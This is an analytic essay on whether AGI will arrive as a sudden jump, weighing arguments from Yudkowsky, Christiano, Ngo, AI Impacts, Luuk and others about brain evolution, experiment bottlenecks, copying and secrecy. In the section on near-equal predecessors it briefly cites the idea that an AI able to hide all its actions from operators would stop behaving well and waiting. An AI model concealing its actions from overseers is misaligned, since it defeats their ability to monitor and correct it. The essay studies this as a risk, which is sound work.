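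Yudkowsky bases his argument about the returns to brain size on energy use. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. But brains grew during human evolution, and Yudkowsky concludes that better brain design made additional brain more worth having. Similarly, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that their total spending on it rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

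We can infer the direction of the effect from this but almost nothing about its size, as Yudkowsky admits. It also measures the value of thinking by the number of surviving descendants, which isn't what anyone wants from AGI. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human intelligence, had one child. Brains have also apparently stopped growing, and Neanderthals may have had larger ones than modern humans. Difficult births may explain the limit, but Yudkowsky doubts that they fully explain it, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived.

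Differences among living people are a better guide to the value of good design. Brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation, and childhood nutrition or disease may explain some of that. Von Neumann did far more than twice the work of an average scientist, though his brain was not twice the size. Something other than size evidently makes a large difference, but nobody knows how far it could raise ability beyond that of the best humans.

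### What natural selection favoured

Christiano replies to the chimpanzee argument that chimpanzees are bad at science because natural selection didn't favour it. A wiki entry, *Changing selection pressures argument*, summarises his reasoning. For most of human evolution, selection didn't favour scientific ability or the accumulation of culture. When it started to, humans improved rapidly. AI developers select for something like scientific ability throughout development, so he doesn't expect a similar jump in AI.

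Christiano has suggested that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably do both much better than humans. He compares this to chess, where a program can beat any human with less computation than an insect's brain performs, though people once thought playing well required all of a person's intelligence. He thinks science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but he isn't sure how much better. If he's right, weak machines built for research could be very useful well before AGI.

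His reply weakens the case for a sudden gain but strengthens the case for a large one. If human brains are poorly suited to science, a machine designed for science might be vastly better at it while using the same amount of computation. Yudkowsky agrees that there is plenty of room for improvement. He points out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that they play chess with a visual system that evolved for spotting tigers. The two men mostly agree about how good AI could eventually be, but disagree about how good earlier systems will be.

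In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument by asking whether simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at accumulating culture. If so, natural selection may have missed an easy improvement, and developers who look for such improvements could make smoother progress. If not, culture may depend on many other abilities, and AI might also improve abruptly once it has them. Ngo gave a 50% chance that such simple changes exist. He gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs, because researchers sometimes ignore good ideas for years, as they did with neural networks.

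He considered three explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture:

- Culture may be of little use until an animal's other skills are good enough (40%). If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through nine learners on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through nineteen, and at 99% it passes through ninety-nine. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make a large difference to how much a group remembers.
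- Culture may have been within reach, but hard for natural selection to favour because it needs several animals at once (45%). Speech is useless without a listener, and a listener gains nothing from a speaker who lies.
- The skills that culture requires may be too complicated to evolve without a long period of preparation (15%).

Only the second explanation fits Christiano's argument well. If his argument needs both a simple change to chimpanzees and developers who never miss simple changes, and the two are independent, it has a 15% chance of holding on Ngo's figures. A commenter asked why Ngo hadn't moved much further towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo changed his mind only a little because he considered his estimates very rough and wasn't confident that he had asked the right questions.

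Rohin Shah thought that if a simple change could make chimpanzees much more intelligent, this would, if anything, support a fast takeoff, because a simple change might do the same for a neural network. He preferred to ask what a process selects for. Suppose he studies physics for years, then needs abstract algebra for work on general relativity and picks it up quickly. His ability in algebra would jump, but his ability in physics would have risen steadily because he had been working on it. Developers work on making AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to rise steadily too.

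Shah is right that what developers select for matters more than whether they are cleverer than natural selection. But Ngo objected that developers may train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the resulting skills carry over to harder work. Scientific ability could then improve quickly once enough other skills were in place, even if nobody was working on it directly, as algebra did in Shah's example.

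### Culture and individual ability

Another reply is that the chimpanzee comparison overstates what a single human brain can do. According to *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies in most species, and only genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans can also pass on what they learned. One participant in the debate about takeoff speeds thought that Stone Age babies raised today in loving families with good schools might well become fairly ordinary adults. If so, people had most of the brain they needed for cities and physics long before they had either, and much of the gap between us and chimpanzees opened later.

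If humans outperform chimpanzees mainly because humans accumulate knowledge, AGI can't gain in the same way. A species can start accumulating knowledge only once, and language models have human knowledge from the start because they train on human writing. The difference between a human and a chimpanzee would then be a poor guide to the difference between AGI and a human.

Yudkowsky makes this objection to his own view in detail, then gives several replies:

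- Culture depends on individual ability. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, he thinks they would probably never understand linear algebra.
- Humans may have gained only a small part of what is possible from sharing knowledge. A person can't copy a skill into somebody else's head, as one AI could with another.
- If speech and writing had already brought most of the gain, it's hard to explain why printing seems to have brought so much more.

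He also considers the objection that the second reply could fail because going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little might be worth more than going from a little to nearly perfect accumulation. Printing is part of his answer. He thinks humans have probably crossed some important thresholds, but he is very sceptical that none remain.

His first reply is persuasive. Two people with the same education can differ enormously in what they discover, which would be strange if culture alone explained discovery. More plausibly, ability and culture multiply each other. But if they do, we can't credit intelligence with the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees and then expect smarter machines to produce a similar gain. Printing is also an awkward example for a sudden takeoff, because its largest effects on science and industry took centuries.

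A small difference in ability could still matter a lot. The participant who described the Stone Age babies also imagined many copies of a twelve-year-old with a thousand years to read the whole internet. These copies would probably discover little. Copies of the same person at nineteen might produce something extremely useful, because they could tell good ideas from bad ones, plan their studies and correct their mistakes. The participant wasn't sure that the change between twelve and nineteen would be gradual. Researchers could try a similar experiment with AI by giving a series of slightly better models the same library and a long time to work.

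### How wide is the human range?

If the best humans are only a little better than ordinary ones, a machine that catches up with ordinary people will soon overtake everybody. Some writers expect this because human brains are so alike. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* reports that the usual argument from brain size doesn't straightforwardly work, and looks at machines' past performance instead.

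| Task | Part of the human range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) to better than any human (2006) | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) to better than any human (2017) | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet, an image-recognition test | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. A program from 1957, probably the first that could play a complete game, had a rating of around 800, a beginner's level. In 2006 an early version of Rybka reached 2902, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. The best program had reached 3558 by July 2020.

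Machines therefore improved at almost the same pace before and after passing the top of the human range, gaining about 43 points a year before and about 47 after. Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, could have expected about 2% of the points against the best program of 2020. The early figures are unreliable, since AI Impacts took the 1957 rating from a graph whose author gave no source, and machines and humans mostly earned their ratings against different opponents. But no plausible correction would reduce five decades to a few months.

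Programs can cross the last part of the human performance range much faster than the rest, as they did in Go. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that programs went from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, within six months. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that AlphaGo's October 2017 version beat the version from May in 89 of 100 games. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months, which would have taken chess programs about eight years at their usual pace.

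The width of the range also depends on which people we compare. The decades in the table include the gap between a beginner who barely knows the rules and someone who has played professionally since childhood, and much of that gap comes from practice. Another participant in the takeoff debate pointed out that the range would be much narrower if we compared how good people would be after extensive training. An employer deciding whether to replace an engineer cares about trained engineers, so the relevant range for AGI may be closer to the last few years of Go than to all thirty.

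### What AlphaZero shows

AlphaZero mastered chess and Go without studying human games. This is good evidence that a machine can go beyond a human culture's accumulated knowledge without learning from it first. It also shows that one fairly simple method can work for several games.

AlphaZero is much weaker evidence that AI improves in jumps. Its creators published a graph that puts its chess rating just below 3500 in 2017. A straight line between the machine records of 2006 and 2020 passes through about 3420 in that year, so AlphaZero was less than two years ahead of the line, even if we trust the graph and ignore differences between rating systems. AlphaZero may have made a larger jump in one program's ability to play many games, but AI Impacts hadn't investigated that, or whether anybody had previously put much effort into building such a program.

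AlphaZero also had an advantage that people doing science lack. A computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly and identify the winner immediately, so AlphaZero could learn from millions of games in a short time. Nobody can simulate a new drug's effects on patients or the fate of a new company nearly as accurately.

### Contests in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems have beaten the best humans at some well-defined tasks and narrowly lost to them at similar ones. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that its system had solved all twelve problems from that year's world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, one more than the best student team. Two months earlier, at a ten-hour programming contest in Tokyo run by the company AtCoder, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak finished first and an OpenAI system second. The Tokyo problem had no perfect answer, so contestants kept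 improving their solutions for as long as they could.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, but a few students solved all six. A year later, GPT-6 Astra still fell well short of humans on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness.

These results show that a system can beat every student team in one programming contest and lose to a human in another. That doesn't fit the idea that AI will reach human level at everything and then quickly pass everyone. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Both contests also suited machines because a computer could check a proposed solution almost immediately, which isn't true of most research.

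### Experiments set a limit on speed

Suppose that 30% of the time in a research project goes on waiting for laboratory results, and that people spend the other 70% thinking, writing and planning. If AI makes that 70% *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{0.3 + 0.7/s}$$

The project goes 2.7 times faster when *s* is 10 and about 3.3 times faster when *s* is 100. Even unlimited speed gives no more than 1/0.3, which is also about 3.3, so a three-year project would still take nearly eleven months. Programmers know this rule as Amdahl's law, because the same limit applies when they speed up only part of a program.

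The share of research time spent waiting varies greatly between fields. Yudkowsky notes that physicists and astronomers schedule every minute on particle accelerators and large telescopes, so faster thinking would do little to speed up their work. But most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that people rather than instruments limit their progress. In pure mathematics there is almost nothing to wait for. He adds that research equipment is slow partly because human thought is slow. If thinking became very fast, faster equipment would be worth building, though building it would take time.

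The limit of 3.3 applies to faster thinking, but better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. If a better scientist needed half as many, and waiting fell in proportion, waiting would take 15% of the original total time and the limit would rise to about 6.7. So how much AGI could speed up research depends heavily on how many experiments a very good thinker could avoid.

### A model of hypothesis testing

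Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, tries to put a number on this. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who chooses one hypothesis at a time to test. The chance of choosing the best one is β, which represents intelligence. Otherwise the researcher picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* of the hypotheses is productive. The chance that a test is productive is therefore

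$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

If every test takes the same time, a more intelligent researcher is faster than a less intelligent one by the ratio of their values of π. Suppose that β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. If half of the pool is productive, the superintelligence is only 1.7 times faster, because guessing already works quite well. If 1% is productive, it is 8.3 times faster. The ratio approaches 0.9/0.1 as *r* approaches zero, so it never exceeds nine, however hard the problem is.

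Luuk also simulated a more complicated version, in which some discoveries have to come before others and most hypotheses lead nowhere. In the simulation of physical science, the ordinary researcher took about as long as 88 tests, and the superintelligence about as long as 10. If each test takes a week, the superintelligence finishes in about ten weeks instead of twenty months. In the simulation of digital work, where tests are fast, the figures were about 90 and 10. If each test takes a minute, the superintelligence finishes in about ten minutes instead of an hour and a half. Intelligence gives a similar advantage in both cases, but only digital work becomes fast enough for a takeoff that lasts days.

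The limit of nine comes from Luuk's choice of 0.1 as β for an ordinary researcher. When he modeled less capable researchers by setting β at 0.009, the limit was 100, and the superintelligence was 55 times faster in the simulation of physical science. Nobody has measured β for real scientists, so we can't use the model to determine how large AGI's advantage would be.

The formula still limits how much a field can gain from choosing better experiments, because no researcher can have more than a 100% chance of a productive test. If one in ten of a field's experiments is productive now, better choices can make the field at most ten times faster, and if half are productive, at most twice as fast. Estimates of how often experiments fail in different fields would therefore show where intelligence could add the most.

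That rule depends on the model's other assumptions, several of which make intelligence look less useful than it may be:

- **Every test takes a fixed time.** Luuk calls this the model's strongest commitment. A clever researcher might invent an instrument that makes every later test faster. He replies that somebody would have to build and check the instrument first, but he accepts that the model leaves out the benefit afterwards.
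- **The researcher tests one hypothesis at a time.** A laboratory with enough equipment can test thousands of compounds at once. Luuk answers that this doesn't shorten a test that takes a year or help when one discovery depends on another. He's right about that, but the researcher in his model also waits when two tests are unrelated.
- **A test gives only a yes or a no.** Real experiments often say something about many hypotheses. Luuk thinks this would change his results only slightly, because his ideal researcher already wastes almost no tests. But one rich experiment might establish several things that the model requires the researcher to confirm separately.
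- **The number of necessary discoveries is fixed.** A better theory might let a scientist calculate results that would otherwise need an experiment, or reach the same goal by a shorter route.

The model overstates the benefit of intelligence in one respect, because its best researcher always knows which untested hypothesis will work. No real scientist could know that from incomplete evidence.

### How much can anyone learn without new experiments?

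Luuk also argues from history that Archimedes couldn't have discovered relativity, even if he was as brilliant as Einstein, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, good observations of the planets and the nineteenth-century experiments on the speed of light. This is a good argument about the observations and experiments. But notation and calculus came from thinking, and somebody who thought much faster or better than Archimedes might have invented both. AGI would therefore need to wait only for the kind of knowledge that comes from observation and experiment.

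A better example is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012. Better thinking about the theory wouldn't have produced the particle any sooner, because engineers first had to build a powerful enough accelerator. Smarter engineers might have built one earlier.

Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how much a superintelligence could learn from data that already exist. He compares it to an entire civilisation in a locked room, searching every piece of evidence for the fastest way to gain more influence outside. He also discusses the argument that if somebody could solve protein structure prediction by thinking alone, molecular nanotechnology (building useful machines molecule by molecule) would probably follow very soon.

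In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shape of a single protein, and molecular nanotechnology hasn't followed. This is only a weak test of Yudkowsky's argument, since no superintelligence has been using the predictions. AlphaFold also relied on experiments, because it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that researchers had worked out over several decades. That slow laboratory work let it predict the rest quickly, but most sciences have no dataset as large and consistent.

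Even with these limits, the gains could be very large. Suppose AGI needed only a ninth as many experiments, as in Luuk's main comparison, and its thinking took no time. In the project that spends 30% of its time waiting, the waiting would fall to about 3% of the original total, so the whole project would go 30 times faster. A ninefold speedup across all of science would produce a decade of progress in about thirteen months. Neither would be close to instant, and both figures assume a machine close to the best possible thinker, which the first AGI may not be.

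The large-gains premise is most plausible for mathematics, software and other work in which a machine can check its own results with little time or computing power. AI research is partly work of this kind, but testing a new idea for training a large model may take weeks on thousands of processors. A thirtyfold speedup in medicine would require eliminating most of the waiting, but a trial that follows patients for five years takes that long no matter who designs it.

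## Whether the two premises together imply a sudden transition

Suppose both premises are true, so that somebody invents AGI on a particular day and it is far more capable than humans at the work that matters most. A sudden change still doesn't follow, because the size of the jump depends on how AGI compares with its predecessor, and the large-gains premise only compares AGI with humans.

Let *A* be the first AGI's score on some measure of useful work, *P* its predecessor's score, and *r* the number of points by which the record had been rising each year. If the predecessor set its record very recently, the jump, in years of earlier progress, is

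$$\frac{A-P}{r}$$

This formula doesn't include the score of people working without AI. In every case in the table, that score is 10, the record had been rising by 5 points a year, and AGI eventually reaches 100.

| Case | Predecessor | First AGI | Jump when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak predecessor | 10 | 100 | 18 years |
| Near-equal predecessor | 90 | 100 | 2 years |
| Weak first version | 10 | 15 | 1 year |

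If the first AGI is ten times as good as people, both premises hold whether its predecessor was weak or nearly as good as the AGI, but the jump from the weak predecessor is nine times as large. If the first AGI is itself weak, the large-gains premise is true only of mature AGI, and almost nothing happens on the day AGI is invented.

These figures assume that progress follows a straight line. If the record had been doubling every year, going from a predecessor at 10 to a first AGI at 100 would be a jump of only 3.3 years. If it had been doubling every three months, as METR's task lengths recently did, the same tenfold gain would be a jump of ten months. A ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts counts, would then take forty doublings, or a trillionfold improvement. So when progress is this fast, the lack of a ten-year jump is poor evidence that nothing abrupt happened. Legislatures and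 rival companies need calendar time to respond, so a tenfold gain overnight could be too much for them however fast the earlier trend was.

To reach the conclusion, a supporter of the argument has to add three claims:

- AGI will have no near-equal predecessor.
- The first version will already have most of the gain.
- Somebody will be able to put it to use quickly.

### Would a near-equal come first?

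Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one, and that this one would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point, and the two then argued about it in September 2021. Yudkowsky disputed that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect, but not that there would be precursors.

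A small difference could become a large one at two points. Slightly better technology might produce much greater ability, as Yudkowsky thinks it did with human brains and with AlphaGo, which contained few new ideas. Or slightly greater ability might have a much greater effect. He said that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, while the first AlphaFold wasn't. In a more worrying example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to behave well and wait, but one that can hide everything does not.

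He also asked for the name of an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. This example is weaker than it looks, because a jump depends on how much better off customers are, and two competitors can differ greatly in market value even when customers gain little from the better one. Shoppers who find two shops nearly equal may still all go to the slightly better one, leaving the worse shop with almost nothing. But if the better shop had never opened, the shoppers would have lost very little.

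Yudkowsky's remark about the first nuclear reactor is a stronger objection to Christiano's argument. He said that a pile of uranium almost able to sustain a chain reaction existed one hour before the reactor did. Smooth progress guarantees that a system almost as capable as AGI will exist first, but it might not exist long enough for anyone to use it. Christiano's argument requires such a system to exist for months or years before AGI, so that people have time to build businesses and defences with it.

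In the same conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano applied their views to Codex, a then-new OpenAI model for writing computer code. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level, because even the best coding assistant deployed earlier was useless. Christiano agreed that Codex was a radically better demonstration, but he thought it was still not useful, and he expected a series of slightly less bad assistants to follow. He thought the deciding question was whether people build the first version of something before or after it would be a really big deal, and that they had built Codex before that point.

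The best question to ask about AGI is probably whether the first general system will have large effects as soon as it is built. If it is too weak to matter much, developers will improve it in public view, and each version will be only slightly better than the last. Coding assistants have improved this way since 2021. If the first general system is already powerful enough to have large effects, there will be no such series of small improvements leading up to it. Byrnes expects this second case, with no useful predecessor to AGI.

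### Starting high

The claim that the first version will have most of the gain is close to what AI Impacts calls "starting high". The first roller coaster, for example, raised the most joy that any roller coaster had caused from zero to some positive number, which is slightly more interesting than the number of roller coasters going from zero to one. AGI might also open up new measures like this, and its first scores on some of them might be high enough to change society. The historical rate of jumps wouldn't be evidence against this, because AI Impacts left out moves from zero when it calculated that rate.

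AI Impacts replies that an important new ability should also improve some older, broader measure. Before roller coasters existed, for example, people already wanted to enjoy themselves and had other ways to do it. If AGI had a new trait that would revolutionise the economy, it's hard to see how that trait could fail to improve something like the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have measured for centuries.

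Suppose the first AGI can hold every published chemistry paper in mind at once. There is no trend line for that ability, but chemists already pay for people and software to search the literature, and they care about the cost of finding a useful compound. If the AGI cuts that cost from $10 million to $9 million, its unprecedented command of the literature has produced only a small gain on the measure chemists care about. If it cuts the cost to $10,000, the gain on that measure is large. The newness of the ability has no bearing on which of these happens.

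The reply depends on somebody looking at the right measure at the right time. Profit can lag ability by years, and a government that uses AGI to plan a war won't publish the results. AI Impacts concedes that it may have failed to look properly at how very unusual technologies affect very broad measures, and says a counterexample would change its mind. Nuclear weapons, the obvious candidate, fit the reply because they brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram as well as in the energy released by fission.

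A supporter could argue instead that there is no such thing as a low-quality AGI, just as half a word processor is no use to a writer. AI Impacts says it doesn't understand the basis for this claim well enough to explain it. Humans show that general intelligence can exist in weaker forms. They also reached their level of intelligence without immediately going far beyond it, although the physical limits on brains may explain that.

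History gives little support for a sudden transition. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggested that the first version of a new technology almost always has very low practical value and that the technology then improves very quickly, though he hadn't rigorously checked how widely this holds. If AGI follows the pattern, the gain comes in the years after the invention, as in the table's case of a weak first version.

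The pattern could fail if people leave a possible technology unbuilt for a long time. A contributor to the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* pointed out that the height of buildings tracked the underlying technology very badly, so someone could set a sudden record just by deciding to build higher. Penicillin was valuable but went unused for about a decade, for what the contributor called stupid reasons. The contributor guessed that dangerous AI abilities won't behave like this, since most of them are worth much more than a tall building. That seems right for abilities that companies know how to sell, but less certain for abilities that companies have agreed not to develop or that need a kind of training nobody has tried on a large scale.

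### Uneven skills

A system that can replace a person at every part of a job will probably be far better than the person at most parts. On this argument, the first AGI must be above human level, so it would bring a large gain by definition.

This is true of the first AGI, but it gives no reason to expect a jump, because people don't have to wait for a machine that can do everything. They can use a machine for what it does well and do the rest themselves. AI Impacts notes that drivers already let computers navigate for them, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation. The same process should occur whenever one kind of system replaces another, which happens often, yet large jumps are rare.

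Open Philanthropy has published a way of measuring how long the partial stage might last. The measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the AI is good enough and that there is enough computing power to replace every person doing the tasks. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a best guess that training AGI will take 10,000 times as much effective computation as training the 20% system, where "effective" means adjusted for better algorithms.

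We can convert that guess into years if we know how fast effective computation grows. Tom Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, cited the same fourfold yearly growth in training computation, along with an estimate that algorithms were becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Together these multiply effective computation by ten each year, so a factor of 10,000 takes four years. If the true factor were 10, the partial stage would last only one year, and AGI's predecessors would have little time to spread. The 10,000 is a guess, and the growth rate might rise or fall before AGI, but a supporter of a jump would have to dispute at least one of these numbers.

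People don't speed up when machines do, though, and by Amdahl's law the human part of a job limits how fast the whole job can go. Suppose a machine does its part of a job 1,000 times faster than a person would. If people still do 10% of the job, measured by the time it originally took, the whole job goes about 10 times faster. If they do 1%, it goes about 91 times faster, and if they do none, it goes 1,000 times faster. Automating the last 1% therefore makes the job about 11 times faster in one step, even though the machine has learned to do only slightly more.

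Christiano expects a milder change. He thinks that by the time people leave a process completely, they will have been modestly improving its output rather than acting as a bottleneck that suddenly disappears. Presumably, a company won't tolerate an elevenfold delay for a small improvement in quality, so it will drop the human step as soon as the results are acceptable without it. Yudkowsky answered that this poorly describes how horses left road transport or how humans left the game of Go.

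Christiano's reply works when a process can run without people at somewhat lower quality. It fails when the machine can't do the last step at all, or when the law requires a human signature. In those cases, removing the last human step could make that kind of work eleven times faster in a day. But there would be a noticeable jump across the whole economy only if many kinds of work lost their last human steps at about the same time. AI research is the most important exception, because a jump in that field could affect all the others.

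### Competing with people

A machine that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better could suddenly be worth a great deal. But AI Impacts pointed out that people differ from one another, as do tasks, so there are many small thresholds rather than a single large one.

Price also makes the threshold less sharp. An employer may prefer a machine that costs $2 an hour to a person who costs $50 an hour even if the machine is worse. For some work the employer will accept twice as many mistakes, but for surgery perhaps no more than a person makes. As machines steadily improve and get cheaper, they will therefore take over work in an order that depends on how much harm mistakes do.

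In the conversation about his essay, Christiano described what he expects at the crossing point. Total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output is growing faster. Suppose human output stays at 100 units while AI output doubles every year.

| AI output | Total output | Growth of the total over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | 11% |
| 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 100 | 200 | 33% |
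| 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 400 | 500 | 67% |

Total output doesn't jump when AI's output passes that of humans. The growth rate changes a lot within a few years, which Christiano called a "somewhat rapid change in derivative", and people living through it might well call it sudden. He thought the important number at the crossing point was how long AI's impact would take to double again, and he guessed about a year, not weeks.

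The sum assumes that AI output counts even when AI is worse than people, which is reasonable for translation or programming but wrong for contests in which only the best competitor gets anything. A trading program that always reacts slightly later than its rivals may earn nothing, and a weapon that nearly penetrates a defence may be worthless. A human-competition threshold is therefore most plausible in finance, war and other direct conflicts. A government worried about the military effects of hard takeoff has more reason to take this argument seriously than one worried about employment.

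### How many copies could run at once?

Once a company has trained one AGI, it can copy the software almost for free. The computers used for training can then run the copies, and there will be a lot of these computers, because training a large model takes far more computation than running it once. The number of AGIs could go from zero to millions within days.

We can estimate how many. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about two. So the computers that processed *D* tokens of training text in a time *T* can later process about 3*D* tokens in the same time, whatever the size of the model. If training covers 100 trillion tokens in 100 days, the calculation is

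$$\frac{3 \times 10^{14}\ \text{tokens}}{8.64 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 35\ \text{million tokens a second}$$

Davidson's own toy calculation gave a similar result of 40 million forward passes a second. A forward pass is one run of the network, which normally produces one token. If ten tokens a second is enough to match a person's speed of thought, these computers could run about 3.5 million copies at human speed.

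Several assumptions could be wrong. The computers may be much less efficient at running a model than at training it, because each copy needs memory for its work in progress. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* starts from memory instead, and estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. Those figures cover the whole industry's chips, so a few million for one very large company is at least plausible.

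The first AGI might also have to think for a long time to do what an expert does quickly. Davidson considers the possibility that it needs a thousand forward passes to match one second of human work. The computers in the example could then do the work of 35,000 people instead of 3.5 million. He points out that this is still a huge increase, since only hundreds of people at AI companies were advancing the best systems at the time of his talk. The hundredfold reduction might also be brief. Another report in Epoch AI's list finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and at that rate it would take less than two years to make up the difference.

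Some forecasts are much higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to use only 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Together, the copies would match the thinking time of 50 million people. The forecast depends on very large efficiency gains during 2027, so it is more a description of what happens after a takeoff than an estimate for the first AGI.

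### Why copies don't create a jump

AI Impacts thinks the argument from copying is confused. Almost every product takes much more effort to develop than to reproduce, and this is especially true of software. If easy copying caused jumps, we would see them everywhere. A better audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each of those computers already had one that was only slightly worse.

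Copying doesn't change the size of a jump, because the number of copies cancels out of the formula. Suppose the company can run *n* copies of either the predecessor or the AGI. Total output then rises from *nP* to *nA*, and earlier progress was *nr* a year, so the jump is (*nA* − *nP*)/*nr*, which equals (*A* − *P*)/*r*. If the AGI is at 100 and the predecessor is at 90, replacing 3.5 million copies of the predecessor with 3.5 million copies of the AGI raises total output by 11%. If the predecessor is at 10, the same replacement raises total output tenfold. Copying makes a jump matter far more to the world because the gain is repeated across millions of copies, but something else has to cause the jump.

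AGI would replace copies of less capable AI systems that already exist. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to deploy tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. If the range of tasks widens each year, an enormous AI workforce will have existed for some time before anyone calls one of its members AGI.

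The *n* doesn't cancel if the predecessor needs human supervision and AGI doesn't. Suppose a company has 2,000 engineers, and each can supervise 20 copies of the predecessor. Then only 40,000 copies can do useful work, even though the company's computers can run 3.5 million. If AGI is slightly better, just good enough to work without supervision, all 3.5 million copies become useful at once, an increase of nearly ninetyfold. In this case a small gain in quality does produce a large jump in output, partly because the system can be copied.

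How likely this is depends on how the need for supervision ends. If one engineer can supervise 20 copies this year, 200 next year and 2,000 the year after, the number of useful copies grows quickly but without a jump, and the last step to full independence adds little. METR's measurements show models gradually completing longer tasks, which suggests that the need for supervision will end gradually too. But a company might check everything until it trusts the system completely and then stop checking all at once, in which case its decision would cause the jump.

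### Spare computing power

A related argument is based on the order in which AI developers search for a design, train a system with it, and run the system. If searching takes much more computation than training, and training takes much more than running, then by the time somebody finds a good design, there will be enough computers to train the system very thoroughly and run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts regards this as a more specific form of the copying argument and answers it the same way, but acknowledges that it may have missed a stronger version that other people find convincing.

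A stronger version would say that the computers, though not necessarily idle, are doing something much less useful until the new design arrives. A data centre full of language models counts as spare computing power for a new method if the method would get far more out of the same machines. Suppose developers run out of good training text, so extra computers stop helping much, and for several years nobody finds a way for AI to keep learning from its own experience. Then somebody finds a method that works really well before anyone has found one that works moderately well. The new method can immediately use all the machines that companies bought in the meantime.

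Nearly every detail of that story is necessary for the transition to be sudden. If text doesn't run out, companies can keep scaling up the old method, and the new one has less of an advantage. If somebody finds a moderately good method first, companies will adopt it and use up some of the spare capacity before the better one arrives. AI Impacts makes the general point, when discussing larger brains, that developers would be unlikely to leave using more hardware until the end if it were a cheap way to get much better results.

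The size of the jump also depends on how quickly developers were already improving. At Davidson's combined rate of ten times a year, a method that made the same computers a thousand times as effective would equal three years of progress. That is less than AI Impacts' threshold, but enough to leave every rival helpless for a while if only one company had the method. The comparison assumes that the old methods would eventually have matched the new one. If they couldn't have done so with any amount of extra computation, as Byrnes believes of language models, a figure in years means very little.

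### Systems developed in private

A transition may look sudden to the public but not to the developers. Yudkowsky expects AGI to appear first as a research prototype, well before any commercial product. When he called Codex a sudden arrival, he was comparing it with the best coding assistant already deployed, and he said explicitly that he wasn't comparing it with OpenAI's earlier internal prototypes. Compared with those prototypes, Codex might look like another incremental step.

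Secrecy produces a jump only if the hidden work goes faster than the public work. Suppose several companies start level and the public record keeps rising by 5 points a year. One company stops publishing for eighteen months. If its hidden system improves at the same rate as everyone else's, both the system and the public record gain 7.5 points, and the release doesn't change the record. If the hidden system improves ten times as fast, it gains 75 points, and its release puts the record 67.5 points above trend, equal to 13.5 years of progress at the usual rate.

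If a company developed AGI in secret, people outside it would have no chance to respond to the early stages. The transition would be hard for them even if each internal version was only slightly better than the last, because they would not get the warning that makes a gradual takeoff safer. An earlier version that is almost as capable protects the world only if someone other than its owner can use it or at least study it.

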